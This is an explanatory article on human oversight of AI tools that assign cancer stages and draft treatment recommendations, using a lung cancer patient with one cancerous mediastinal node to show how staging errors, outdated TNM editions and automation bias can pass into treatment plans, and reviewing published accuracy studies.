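# Human oversight of automated cancer staging and treatment recommendations

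## Cancer stage, treatment choice and the clinician who decides

A cancer's stage describes how far the disease has spread. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's outlook and to choose treatment. Until recently, people did all of this work. Radiologists read the scans, pathologists examined the tissue, and a clinician combined their findings into a stage. Software can now do parts of the work, such as marking a suspicious lymph node on a scan or drafting a treatment plan, while a clinician or a panel of clinicians makes the final decision. This arrangement is called human oversight. How well it protects a patient depends partly on the details of staging, because a single lymph node can change the treatment.

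### The TNM code

Doctors write the stage of most solid cancers in an international code called TNM. T describes the primary tumour, where the cancer began. N describes the regional lymph nodes, small immune organs that often catch the first cells to spread. M records distant metastases, growths in other parts of the body.

Each type of cancer has its own rules for the numbers. In non-small cell lung cancer, by far the most common kind of lung cancer, T depends on the tumour's width and what it has grown into, and N depends on where the cancerous nodes are. N0 means no nodes are cancerous. N1 nodes are inside the lung or at its root, on the tumour's side. N2 nodes are in the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) on the tumour's side, or just below the fork of the windpipe. N3 nodes are on the opposite side of the chest or above the collarbone. The American Cancer Society's *Non-small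 Cell Lung Cancer Stages* explains all the categories in plain language.

A table then converts the three categories into a stage group, from 0 to IV. The current table for lung cancer comes from the ninth edition of TNM, in force since January 2025, and hospitals in England can find it in NHS Digital's *Lung (ICD10 C34)*. The table does not simply add up the category numbers, so a tumour wider than 7 cm with no cancer in the lymph nodes and a 1 cm tumour with cancer in two mediastinal node stations (numbered zones on a standard map of the chest's lymph nodes) are both stage IIIA. Any distant metastasis makes the cancer stage IV, whatever T and N are. The groups track survival fairly closely. *Precision Perioperative Treatment for Resectable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Isaacs, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate five-year survival of 82% for stage IA, 47–52% for stage II and 19–36%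 for stage III.

Suppose a patient has a 2.5 cm lung tumour, cancer in one mediastinal station on the same side, and no distant spread. The tumour is T1c because it is between 2 and 3 cm wide and has not invaded its surroundings. The ninth edition of TNM splits N2 into N2a, for one station, and N2b, for several, so this patient has T1c N2a M0 disease, which is stage IIB. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* (Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the new rules with nearly the same case, a 65-year-old man with a 3 cm tumour and cancer in the station below the windpipe's fork. The eighth edition put him in stage IIIA, so software that mixes editions can assign the wrong stage even when it reads the scan correctly.

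Small changes in the node findings would change this patient's stage considerably. A second cancerous node station on the same side would make it IIIA, and one on the opposite side would make it IIIB. With no cancerous nodes, the stage would be IA3.

### Clinical and pathological stage

Doctors judge the clinical stage before treatment, from examination, imaging and biopsy. They determine the pathological stage later, from the tissue that surgeons remove. A small c or p marks which stage is meant, so cN0 means that no cancer was detected in the lymph nodes before surgery. Whoever chooses the first treatment has only the clinical stage to rely on.

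Imaging alone cannot reliably show whether lymph nodes contain cancer. CT, the standard X-ray scan, shows a node's size but not its contents, and inflammation can enlarge a node that has no cancer. PET-CT adds a tracer that collects in tissue with a high sugar uptake, which includes most cancers but also inflamed nodes. Argentieri and colleagues quote pooled figures from an older meta-analysis, in which CT detected cancer in 61% of patients with cancerous nodes and correctly ruled it out in 79% of those without. The figures for PET-CT were 85% and 90%. On those figures, PET-CT still misses about one in seven patients whose nodes contain cancer, so doctors try to sample a suspicious node with a needle when the result matters.

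Doctors can overestimate or underestimate how far cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. In *A multicenter prediction model for false-positive clinical nodal disease*, Isaka, Kaburaki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 251 patients from three Japanese hospitals who had tumours under 4 cm and whose doctors had judged the nodes cancerous before surgery. Pathologists found no cancer in the nodes of 72 of them (28.7%). In another 45, whom doctors had staged as N1, the cancer had already reached the mediastinum. Because all 251 patients had been judged to have cancerous nodes, these figures do not show how often doctors miss cancer in nodes they judge clear. Isaka and colleagues also cite a large cohort in which the full clinical and pathological TNM codes matched in only 54.6% of cases.

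The pathological stage is usually the best reference standard available, but it has limits. A pathologist would ordinarily examine six or more node stations before recording pN0, but NHS Digital tells staff to record pN0 even when fewer were examined, as long as all of them were clean. Drug treatment before surgery can also clear cancer from a node before a pathologist examines it, so a clean node after such treatment does not show that the original clinical stage was wrong. Isaacs and colleagues review NeoADAURA, a trial of drug treatment before lung surgery, in which 53% of patients who started with N2 disease and took osimertinib had a lower node category afterwards.

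### Why the stage does not settle the treatment

Staging describes a cancer, while treatment stratification sorts patients into groups that receive different treatments, using stage as one of several inputs. For example, Isaacs and colleagues report that the US approval of durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug, covers tumours that surgeons can remove, that measure at least 4 cm or have reached lymph nodes, and that have no known ALK rearrangement or common EGFR mutation. The rule does not use stage groups, so a tumour of exactly 4 cm with clean nodes can qualify even though it is only stage IB. NICE, England's advisory body on treatments, uses the same size-or-node test for nivolumab, a related drug, when doctors give it with chemotherapy before surgery. The patient with the 2.5 cm tumour is below the size threshold and meets the test only because the cancer has reached a lymph node.

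Changes in the genes EGFR and ALK are biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour that help to predict which drugs will work. About 35% of patients with non-small cell lung cancer have a genetic change that a drug can target. For tumours with EGFR mutations or ALK rearrangements that respond to targeted drugs, specialist societies advise against immunotherapy before surgery. Nakajima and Eapen (2026), in *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making*, explain that immunotherapy may do little for these patients and can make a later targeted drug dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues cite lung inflammation in as many as 38% of patients who took the targeted drug osimertinib after the immunotherapy durvalumab. Two patients with the same stage may therefore need different drugs, so a treatment recommendation made before the gene results arrive is premature even if the stage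 is accurate.

The lung table has no column for grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer cells look. Grade is very important in other cancers. In prostate cancer, for instance, it helps doctors choose between immediate treatment and monitoring.

Treatment also depends on the patient's condition. An operation that would suit the tumour may be too much for someone with failing lungs or a weak heart, and doctors may offer radiotherapy instead. The patient's wishes matter too, because the choice can have serious consequences. According to Isaka and colleagues, between 32.5% and 44.9% of patients in the trials of immunotherapy around surgery had severe side effects or worse, and roughly a fifth never had surgery. NICE's *Lung cancer* (2019), the guideline for doctors in England, includes the patient's right to take part in discussions and make an informed decision.

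Experts can disagree even with all of this information. *Unlocking the potential of immunotherapy*, a 2026 article on lung cancers that surgeons can remove, reports that a panel of the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer failed to reach consensus on chemotherapy with immunotherapy before surgery for stage II disease. Only 65% of the panel supported it for all such patients. Opponents thought the evidence was too weak and worried that some patients would never get to surgery. Most of the relevant trials used the seventh or eighth edition, so patients like the one here entered them as stage IIIA. The trial results for N2 disease are therefore still relevant to these patients, even though their new label is IIB.

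### What happens if the node is missed

The table compares the same patient in two cases, one where someone notices the cancerous node and one where nobody does. In both, the patient is assumed to be fit for surgery and to have a tumour with no EGFR or ALK change.

| | Node found | Node missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical TNM | T1c N2a M0 | T1c N0 M0 |
| Stage group, ninth edition | IIB | IA3 |
| Usual first treatment | Chemotherapy with immunotherapy, then surgery | Surgery |
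| Brain scan before treatment, in England | Yes | No, unless the patient has neurological symptoms |

The treatment row follows *Global advances and future directions in lung cancer care*, a 2026 expert consensus in which surgery is the standard for stage I, and the preferred treatment for stages II and III is immunotherapy with chemotherapy, given either before surgery or both before and after it. This is the usual course, but it can vary because treatment for stage II is disputed. The brain scan is easier to overlook. NICE ties brain imaging to the clinical stage, so understaging (assigning a lower stage than the reference standard shows) also removes a test that might have found further spread.

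Surgery gives doctors a second chance to stage the cancer correctly. The surgeon normally removes lymph nodes along with the tumour, and if these include the affected nodes, the pathologist will find the cancer and correct the stage. The patient can then have drug treatment after the operation, but has lost the chance to have it beforehand. A patient who is unfit for surgery and has radiotherapy to the tumour alone has no nodes removed, so the error may stay hidden until the cancer grows.

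### From the first scan to the treatment

A patient like this one first has a contrast-enhanced CT scan of the chest. NICE recommends that the scan also cover the liver, adrenal glands and lower neck, and that doctors perform it before any biopsy. Patients who might be curable also have PET-CT. A specialist samples a lymph node if it is at least 10 mm across its short axis or shows up on PET-CT, provided the result would affect the treatment plan. The specialist usually passes a thin tube with an ultrasound probe into the airway and pushes a needle through the airway wall into the node.

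Sampling only the suspicious node can miss cancer in others. Nakajima and Eapen cite a study in which systematically sampling the stations raised sensitivity for N2 and N3 disease by 9%. Systematic sampling matters more under the ninth edition, because a doctor cannot call a case N2a without some confidence that the neighbouring stations are free of cancer.

The radiologist and the pathologist write up their findings, the laboratory reports the biomarkers, and the case goes to a tumour board, known in the UK as a multidisciplinary team meeting. There, specialists, typically radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists, agree a treatment plan for each patient. They have to reconcile conflicting reports and judge whether a surgeon can remove the whole tumour. Sometimes they also decide the stage. At the hospitals that Isaka and colleagues studied, when a needle could not reach a lymph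 node, the specialists discussed the images and decided the node category together. The board's plan is a recommendation, which a treating clinician takes to the patient.

Software can be used at almost any of these steps. It can measure the tumour or mark nodes on the scan, pick out cancer on a digital image of a tissue slide and, at later steps, work from the written record. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* describes TrustedMDT, a system with one component that summarises the patient's record, one that works out the stage and one that drafts a treatment plan. All three run inside the meeting software that the tumour board already uses. The system's approved evaluation uses anonymous past cases and then simulated meetings, so for now its advice does not affect real patients' care.

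The stage of the process at which software is used affects what a clinician can check. *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI models built from 1,000 cases at more than ten Chinese hospitals. For the treatment question, the model either receives the cancer stage that expert clinicians assigned, or receives only the patient's records and goes straight to a recommendation. A hospital that worked in the second way would have no separate step for confirming the cancer stage. If the model had missed the mediastinal node, the clinician would see a sensible-looking plan for stage IA3 and would have to work backwards to find the mistake.

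### Support, oversight and automation bias

Decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a classification or a recommendation about one patient. The reviewer is the clinician who can accept, change or reject that output before it affects care. Software that drafts a plan recommending surgery first is decision support if the plan takes effect only after the tumour board approves it.

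Software acts autonomously when its output changes care without a clinician's decision, for example by cancelling a needle biopsy because it rates the nodes as normal. A product can do this even if its description suggests otherwise. A tool that sends only suspicious scans to a radiologist acts autonomously on the scans that no radiologist opens. The scenario that Hao and colleagues have in mind for their records-only task is also close to autonomous, since a patient uploads the documents and receives a recommendation without manual staging.

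Human oversight means that a person can understand the software's output well enough to judge it, and can change or stop it before it does harm. Having a clinician at the end of the process is necessary but far from sufficient, because a clinician's signature adds very little protection if nobody has compared the stage with the scan. The reviewer needs access to the scan and reports behind the output, the authority to overrule it, and enough time to check it, even in a crowded meeting.

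Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output against better evidence, or to miss what the tool did not flag. Both errors can affect the patient with the 2.5 cm tumour. In the first, the tool returns N0 and the reviewer signs it off, even though the PET-CT report in the same file mentions uptake in a mediastinal node. In the second, the tool marks only the tumour, and no report contradicts it. The radiologist looks only where the marks are, but would probably have searched the mediastinum station by station without the tool. A careful reading of the file would catch the first error, but catching the second takes a fresh search of the whole scan, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

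## How software assigns a cancer stage

A staging tool can wrongly return N0 for the patient with the 2.5 cm tumour because the radiologist never mentioned the mediastinal node, or because the software missed a clear description of it in the report. The reviewer sees the same "N0" either way, so finding the mistake takes some knowledge of how the tool got from its input to a stage. Some tools start from scans or tissue slides, and others from the reports that doctors write about them.

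### Tools that read scans and slides

An imaging tool usually begins by using a neural network, trained on scans with hand-drawn outlines, to mark the regions that look like a tumour or a lymph node. The software then measures them. For this patient it would need the tumour's greatest diameter, which largely sets the T category, and the short axis of each node. Finally, it classifies each node as probably cancerous or probably not and works out which station the node is in, because the N category depends on both.

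Software for tissue slides works in the same order at a much smaller scale. A scanned slide is too large for most models to process whole, so the software cuts it into tiles, scores each tile for cancer and joins the high-scoring tiles into a map. Pathologists can use these maps to search lymph nodes for small deposits of cancer. Somebody still has to count the affected nodes, or note where they came from, before the map can be used to assign an N category.

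Other models assign a category directly from the image. *CRCFound*, a model for CT scans of colorectal cancer, sorts patients into T1–T2 or T3–T4, N0 or N1–N2, and M0 or M1. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the feature than to one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). From images alone, the AUROC was 0.874 for T, 0.841 for N and 0.790 for M. It fell to 0.731 for choosing among stages I to IV. A version that also used the text of radiology reports did better on all four tasks. These two-way splits are coarser than real staging, and a result of "N1–N2" doesn't tell the reviewer which nodes to check.

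### Tools that read reports

Radiologists and pathologists detect and measure the cancer before they write a report, but they often don't state its stage. *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment* (Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of PET-CT reports on non-small cell lung cancer in which only 6% gave the TNM stage explicitly and 22% had incomplete staging information. A text-reading tool is designed to supply the missing stage by extracting the findings from the report, applying the staging rules, and giving T, N, M and a stage group.

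Older tools used handwritten rules. The system in *Cancer staging data collection using rules-based natural language processing* first searches a pathology report for a TNM code that the pathologist typed. If it finds none, it derives the categories from the recorded findings. Such rules can work well on familiar wording. In *How Natural Language Processing Can Aid With Pulmonary Oncology*, a rule-based lung cancer tool got T right in 92% of 97 validation reports, N in 92%, and both in 85%.

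Later tools learned the link between text and stage from examples. Kefeli, Berkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable and automated classification of TNM stage from pathology reports*, trained separate models for T, N and M, together called BB-TEN, on public pathology reports from 23 cancer types. BB-TEN assigns a category directly from the report, without first listing findings. An earlier kind of model could take in only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and about two thirds of the training reports were longer than that, so the software cut off the end. When the researchers tested N on reports from a New York hospital, the best short-input model had an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.912 for the version of BB-TEN that took in 2,048 tokens.

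A large language model needs fewer examples because developers can write the staging rules into its instructions, called the prompt. *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes in detail how developers adapted GLM-4-Air, a general-purpose model, to stage non-small cell lung cancer from Chinese imaging reports.

### The lung cancer patient, step by step

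Suppose the report on the patient from the previous section describes a 25 mm mass in the right upper lobe, one enlarged lymph node to the right of the windpipe with high tracer uptake, and no disease elsewhere. GLM-4-Air would process it roughly as follows.

1. **Extract the findings for T.** The prompt lists what the model must look for: the tumour's greatest diameter, its lobe, growth across lobes, further cancer nodules in the same lung, and invasion of named structures. Here the model should record 25 mm, right upper lobe, and "no" or "none" for the rest.
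2. **Apply the T rules from the worst category down.** The model checks the conditions for T4, then T3, then T2. None applies, so size decides. A tumour over 20 mm and up to 30 mm is T1c.
3. **Apply the N rules in a separate prompt.** An explicit phrase such as "enlarged lymph nodes" counts as evidence of spread, whereas "mild uptake" alone does not. A cancerous mediastinal node on the tumour's side is N2.
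4. **Apply the M rules in a third prompt.** The report describes no distant disease, so the answer is M0.
5. **Look up the stage group.** A fixed table, with no language model involved, converts T1c N2 M0 into stage IIIA.

The developers used separate prompts for T, N and M because the model confused the criteria when one prompt contained them all. Over four versions of the prompt, accuracy for T rose from 18.7% to 65% with the same underlying model. Some of the remaining errors arose because the model was poor at comparing measurements with thresholds. In a development test, it recognised only 42.9% of T1c tumours. The developers then fine-tuned it, adjusting the model itself using reports with worked answers, and the figure rose to 92.9%. A hospital buying such a tool can therefore learn little about its accuracy from the name of the underlying model, because accuracy also depends on the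 prompt and the fine-tuning.

### Four ways to get the wrong stage

The model could complete all five steps as designed and still assign this patient the wrong stage, because the table in step 5 comes from the eighth edition of TNM. This is one of four kinds of error, and a reviewer would have to check a different place for each.

| Error | How it could affect this patient | Where a reviewer could find it |
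|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong or absent in the report | The radiologist does not mention the node, and the tool returns N0 | The scan or a tissue sample |
| Finding misread | The report describes the node, but the tool returns N0 | The report |
| Rule misapplied | The tool places the node correctly but calls it N1 | The TNM definitions |
| Outdated rule table | The tool returns N2 and stage IIIA | The edition the tool uses |

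**Errors in the report** are common enough to affect staging even when the scan is the same. In *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 81 reports, written by nine radiologists who each reported on the same nine lung cancer cases. Two other radiologists assigned the TNM labels. If all nine reports on each case had supported the same category, the number of reports in each category would be a multiple of nine, but 44 reports were T4, 22 were N2 and six were N1. Inconsistent labelling may explain some of this, but more likely the radiologists described the same images differently. Even a tool that read the reports perfectly would give some of these patients a different stage depending on who wrote the report.

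Models often misread a report by listing only some of its findings. *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a PET-CT report that listed seven regions with affected lymph nodes, of which the model cited three. In oesophageal cancer the N category rises with the number of cancerous nodes, so the omission produced the wrong category. Models can also mistake harmless findings for cancer. An early version of the GLM-4-Air tool treated cysts and other minor abnormalities as metastases, and its developers had to add a list of phrases that should not count.

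Errors in applying staging rules tend to involve anatomy. In the pancreatic cancer reports that Fujisawa and colleagues studied, the model handled tumour size well but blood vessels poorly. It did not treat a tumour's contact with a vessel as a potentially important sign of invasion, and it did not link a blocked splenic vessel with growth beyond the pancreas.

Developers sometimes write a doubtful rule into the tool. In *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one report described a suspected metastatic bone tumour in a vertebra. The model first returned M1a. After the developers listed the vertebrae among the T4 invasion sites, it returned T4, which they counted as a correction. However, T4 applies to a lung tumour that has grown directly into the spine. A separate deposit in a vertebra is a distant metastasis, which makes the cancer stage IV.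 Unless this tumour had reached the bone directly, the new answer was also wrong, and the tool would repeat the mistake in similar cases.

Hedged wording makes it hard to tell a misread finding from a misapplied rule. Yeh and colleagues discuss a report of a 47 mm mass with "possible invasion into the left pulmonary artery" and a small nodule in the other lung, "possibly inflammatory or metastasis". The radiologists who labelled the data disregarded both possibilities and recorded T2b and M0. Two experienced clinicians on the research team took both into account and recorded T4 and M1a. The report described no significantly enlarged nodes, so the cancer was stage IIA by the first reading and stage IV by the second. Developers have to choose how the software treats such words, and the reviewer ought to know what they chose. When the GLM-4-Air team tried a more lenient policy for metastases,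 the model wrongly returned M1 or "cannot be determined" in 23 to 30% of reports.

### When the rule table is out of date

This patient's cancer would have been stage IIIA under the eighth edition, but it is IIB under the ninth because only one N2 station is affected. A reviewer who compared the output with the scan would find the tumour and the node where the tool had marked them, and might well approve the stage.

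Even the label IIB is ambiguous unless the edition is clear. In the eighth edition, a T1 tumour with N1 nodes was stage IIB, so a reader who sees "IIB" in an old record may assume the cancer has not reached the mediastinum. In the ninth edition, IIB covers this patient, whose cancer has reached the mediastinum.

Updating the tool would take more than replacing the final table. The GLM-4-Air prompt has a single N2 category, so the output does not distinguish one affected station from several. The developers would have to add N2a and N2b, relabel the training reports and fine-tune the N model again. BB-TEN has a similar limitation. Kefeli and colleagues removed the letters after each category before training, which would have turned N2a into N2. They acknowledge that substantial changes to the definitions would require retraining.

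Old records also cause problems because the same tumour can have a different category under each edition of the staging rules. *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation* (2024), which used lung cancer pathology reports from a South Korean hospital, excluded all reports written before 2017 because they followed the sixth or seventh edition. A model trained on all the reports together would have had contradictory labels for the same findings.

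A new staging edition can also make an old safety assessment misleading. The GLM-4-Air team graded each error by its likely effect on treatment and counted any confusion between N2 and N3 as minor because both meant stage III. Under the ninth edition, the same confusion could move this patient between stages IIB and IIIB.

Countries and specialties also have their own rules. Fujisawa and colleagues used the Japanese classification of pancreatic cancer, which defines T3 by growth beyond the pancreas. Gynaecologists stage many cancers with the FIGO system, named after their international federation, which revises the rules for each cancer separately. A reviewer can catch an outdated table without opening the scan, but only if the output shows which system and edition the tool used.

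### Agreement with a report and agreement with tissue

Many researchers check a tool's answers against a reference standard set by doctors, who assign a stage from the same report. This fairly tests how well the tool reads the report and applies the staging rules, but it cannot detect a mistake in the report. Suppose the radiologist overlooks the patient's mediastinal node. The tool and the doctor both assign N0, so the researchers count the tool's answer as correct, although the patient has N2a disease. A tool could score 100% and still understage every patient whose radiologist had missed a node.

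Comparing the tool's stage with the pathological stage, which is based on tissue removed at surgery, exposes these errors. Yao and colleagues made this comparison for 200 patients who had surgery for oesophageal cancer without earlier drug treatment or radiotherapy. They gave three language models the patients' 1,134 CT and PET-CT reports. The best model, INF-72B, got T right in 68% of patients, N in 65.5% and the overall stage in 61.5%. Before surgery, clinicians had got T right in 44.5%, N in 42% and the overall stage in 39.5%.

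CT and PET-CT often cannot show how deeply a tumour has grown into the wall of the oesophagus, so the low scores do not mean that the model was bad at reading. Yao and colleagues found cases in which the model correctly extracted the number of affected nodes from the PET-CT report, but the pathologist counted a different number.

Tissue also has a drawback as a reference standard, because it is available only for patients who have surgery. Among the 200 patients, eight had T4 tumours, 18 had N3 disease and none had distant metastases, so the study could not test M staging. The best model understaged 14 of the 22 patients with stage IV disease, which in oesophageal cancer can include advanced local or nodal disease without distant metastases. Yao and colleagues report error margins of about one percentage point for its overall results, but with 200 patients the real uncertainty is closer to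 six or seven points in either direction.

### How accurate the tools are

Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, used a reference standard between these two. Senior radiologists reviewed both the PET-CT images and the reports of 552 patients with lung, breast, liver, pancreatic, kidney or prostate cancer, so they could correct mistakes in a report but could not see anything the scan had missed. The table compares this study's results with those of the others.

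| Study and input | Reference standard | T | N | M | Rare or absent categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kefeli and colleagues: pathology reports, many cancers | Stage in the hospital's tumour registry | 0.942 (AUROC) | 0.912 (AUROC) | 0.815 (AUROC) | M1, 6.7% of training reports |
| Xu and colleagues: PET-CT reports, six cancers (ChatGPT 5) | Senior radiologists' reading of scan and report | 84% | 79% | 76% | T4 and N3 |
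| *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning*: imaging reports, lung | Physicians' reading of the same report | 92% | 86% | 92% | N1 (3 of 100), M1b (4 of 100) |
| Yeh and colleagues: CT reports, lung | Radiologists' labels for each report | 70% | 91% | 89% | M1b (2 of 81), T3 (1 of 81) |
| Fujisawa and colleagues: CT reports, pancreas | One radiologist's reading of the same report | 84.1% | 92.1% | 98.0% | T1 and T2 (13 of 101 together) |
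| Yao and colleagues: CT and PET-CT reports, oesophagus | Pathological stage after surgery | 68% | 65.5% | Not tested | T4 (8 of 200), N3 (18 of 200), no M1 |

The results in the table are not directly comparable, because the cancers, languages and models differ and BB-TEN's AUROC values are not percentages of correct answers. Still, the only study that used tissue from every patient as its reference has the lowest T and N results, as one would expect if radiology reports themselves often differ from the pathology.

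The fine-tuned lung model's overall figures do not show a problem that directly affects the patient with the mediastinal node. In the final test of 100 reports, the published precision and recall imply that the model returned N0 for 47. Physicians had read N2 or N3 disease in five of those 47. The model also recognised only eight of the 18 N3 cases. Its perfect result for N1 was based on only three reports.

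The same study shows that accuracy for the stage group can overstate how well a model stages cancer. The model got the group right in 90% of cases, but got T, N and M all right in only 77%. In the other 13% of cases, the group was right even though at least one of T, N and M was wrong. Such a mistake can still affect treatment, for example under the size-or-node test for durvalumab.

A tool can get almost every case in a rare category wrong and still have high overall accuracy. The system with the best joint result in the study by Yeh and colleagues was right about M in 89% of reports, but it recognised only four of the ten M1a cases and neither of the two M1b cases. Its training data contained no M1a cases. Scarce examples were only part of BB-TEN's difficulty with M. Kefeli and colleagues checked five training reports labelled M1 and found that two of the labels did not fit the definition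 of distant metastasis.

The PET-CT results deserve the most caution. Of the 552 patients, 420 had no distant metastases, so a program that returned M0 for everyone would also have scored 76% on M. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5 was right overall in 82% of cases. This is higher than its accuracy for either N or M, which would be impossible if a correct overall answer required T, N and M all to be right. Their patient table includes N2 and N3 for liver, kidney and prostate cancer, although the eighth edition has only N0 and N1 for these cancers. Some of the reference answers may therefore be wrong, and the reported lead over junior radiologists (82% against 77%) is weak evidence that the model is better.

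In both studies, some authors also had a commercial connection to the model that did best. The lung study lists an affiliation with Zhipu AI, which co-developed GLM-4-Air, and the oesophageal study lists one with INF Technology, whose team developed INF-72B. Neither study tested its model on patients from an independent source.

FIGO staging produces a single stage instead of separate T, N and M categories. Martín-Noguerol, López-Úbeda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated FIGO Staging in Radiology*, tested a general-purpose model on MRI reports and compared its stage for each report with an annotated label. With step-by-step instructions, the model matched the label for 80.5% of 261 cervical cancers and 90.6% of 555 endometrial cancers. Its stage was off by two or more in 23 of about 51 errors for cervical cancer and 37 of about 52 for endometrial cancer. The 2023 FIGO rules for endometrial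 cancer also use microscopic features of the tumour that MRI cannot show, so an MRI report alone may not contain enough information for the final stage.

### Whether quotations and confidence reveal errors

A reviewer with little time needs some sign of which outputs to doubt. One approach is to make the model quote its evidence. Yao and colleagues required the model to quote the radiology report for each decision, and their software rejected any answer whose quotation did not match the report exactly. INF-72B's accuracy for N was 65.5% with this method, up from 57% with ordinary step-by-step instructions. The prompt also set out the staging rules, so the quotations may not account for the whole gain.

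The check prevents the model from citing a finding that isn't in the report, but it does not show what the model left out. In the case with seven affected regions, the three that the model cited were in the report, so a reviewer who checked only the quotation would have found nothing wrong. The reviewer had to read the rest of the report to find the other four. Quotations are much better at exposing a false N2 than a false N0, because there is often no sentence to quote for an N0.

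The rationale that software gives for a category can also be less accurate than the category itself. In *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation*, the best model matched the reference T and N categories 93.4% of the time, but its rationale matched only 86.4% of the time. A faulty rationale is a good reason to recheck the category, though the category may be right.

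Running the model several times is a limited check on its answers. Xu and colleagues submitted every report to ChatGPT 5 three times, and the answers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). But the model was wrong about N in 21% of cases, so it must often have repeated the same mistake. Martín-Noguerol and colleagues examined a small group of reports in which the model disagreed with the reference label under all three sets of instructions. They suggest that such cases could help flag doubtful reports, but when they reviewed them, only a minority of the labels looked questionable.

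A more practical safeguard is to have the tool list missing information. Fujisawa and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do this for each pancreatic cancer report. A radiologist had found missing information about the primary tumour (T) in five reports, lymph nodes (N) in 35 and metastases (M) in two. The model identified all of the gaps for T and M and 85.7% of those for N. It tended to overlook a missing node count when the report said "multiple". It found only three of the six gaps in information about whether a surgeon could remove the tumour. The radiologist considered resectability impossible to classify from three reports, but the model classified all three tumours as locally advanced and unresectable.

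None of these studies tested whether a model's stated confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. A tool that assigns N0 with "95% confidence" may have based that figure on a report that never mentioned the lymph nodes.

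## How software turns a stage into a treatment recommendation

Suppose the staging tool correctly records the patient with the 2.5 cm lung tumour and one cancerous mediastinal node as T1c N2a M0, stage IIB. The usual treatment would be chemotherapy with immunotherapy, then surgery. Some software finds the treatment by looking up the stage in a guideline. Other software estimates the patient's risk from tissue slides and clinical data, to help doctors decide how much treatment is worthwhile. The newest systems use a large language model to retrieve guideline passages and draft a plan. The treatment step normally uses the stage without checking it, so a wrong N category can carry over into the recommendation.

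### Guideline rules applied to a stage

A treatment guideline is close to a list of if-then rules, which makes it fairly easy to program. The software fills in the facts each rule needs, such as the stage, the tumour's cell type, its gene changes and the patient's fitness, and returns the matching treatment. A reviewer can read the rule and see which facts triggered it. The rules are less helpful when there are several options or the patient has a problem the guideline doesn't cover.

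LCAgent, which Hao and colleagues developed alongside their test of lung cancer cases, uses a language model within this kind of structure. Like the GLM-4-Air tool, it assigns T, N and M separately and combines them with a fixed rule. It then extracts the other facts that affect treatment and matches the patient to a clinical scenario. The prompt includes only the guideline passages for that scenario, and the model must keep its recommendation within them. The developers chose this design because a model handles the guidelines poorly when they are all in one prompt.

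If the staging component returned N0 for the patient with the mediastinal node, the error would pass through a system like this roughly as follows.

1. The combining rule turns T1c N0 M0 into stage IA3.
2. The matching step selects the scenario for a small tumour that has not spread.
3. The prompt receives the guideline passages for that scenario, which do not include drug treatment before surgery for N2 disease.
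4. The model recommends surgery first and cites the guideline accurately.

If a staging category is wrong, every later step still works as designed. The restriction that prevents the model from inventing a treatment also excludes the right one. A reviewer who compares the plan with the guideline will find that they match, so this comparison won't reveal the staging error.

Such errors would be common at current accuracy. Even in LCAgent's best result, at least one of T, N and M was wrong in about a quarter of cases. Not every staging error changes the treatment, though. Hao and colleagues tried to measure how many do by testing models with and without the experts' stage. The results are hard to interpret. Without the stage, Grok 4's score for matching the clinicians' plans on Chinese records fell from 65 to 48 out of 100, but GLM-4.6V's rose from 45 to 52, even though GLM-4.6V had staged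 only 39% of cases correctly. The researchers seem to have drawn the patients for each task separately, so the differences may partly reflect different patients. They also used another language model for the scoring.

### Scores that predict risk

Patients with the same stage can have very different outlooks, so a risk model gives each patient a score meant to distinguish them. A prognostic score estimates how likely the cancer is to return, whereas a predictive score estimates how much a patient would gain from a particular treatment. Doctors often use prognostic scores to choose treatment, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that patients at higher risk have more to gain.

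After surgery for breast cancer that responds to hormones and lacks high levels of the protein HER2, patients usually take endocrine therapy, which blocks the effect of hormones. Doctors must decide who needs additional treatment. Many already order Oncotype DX, a test that measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour and converts it into a recurrence score. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* describes two new scores, presented at a conference in May 2026. AI-Path uses a scan of the ordinary stained tissue slide. AI-PathClinRS combines the slide with the Oncotype DX score and clinical features of the tumour.

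Both scores estimate the risk that the cancer will return in a distant part of the body. They are meant to inform the decision whether to intensify treatment after surgery, for instance with CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow cell division. The researchers developed the combined score on 4,233 patients from a large trial called TAILORx and tested it on another 2,086. They also studied 979 patients from Chicago. None of the TAILORx patients had cancer in their armpit lymph nodes.

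The main measure was the C-index, roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one whose cancer returns sooner has the higher score. It uses the same scale as AUROC. In TAILORx, AI-Path reached 0.678, compared with 0.640 for Oncotype DX. The difference was larger for recurrences after five years, at 0.650 compared with 0.568. AI-PathClinRS reached 0.730 in the validation group, so it ranked about one pair of patients in four in the wrong order.

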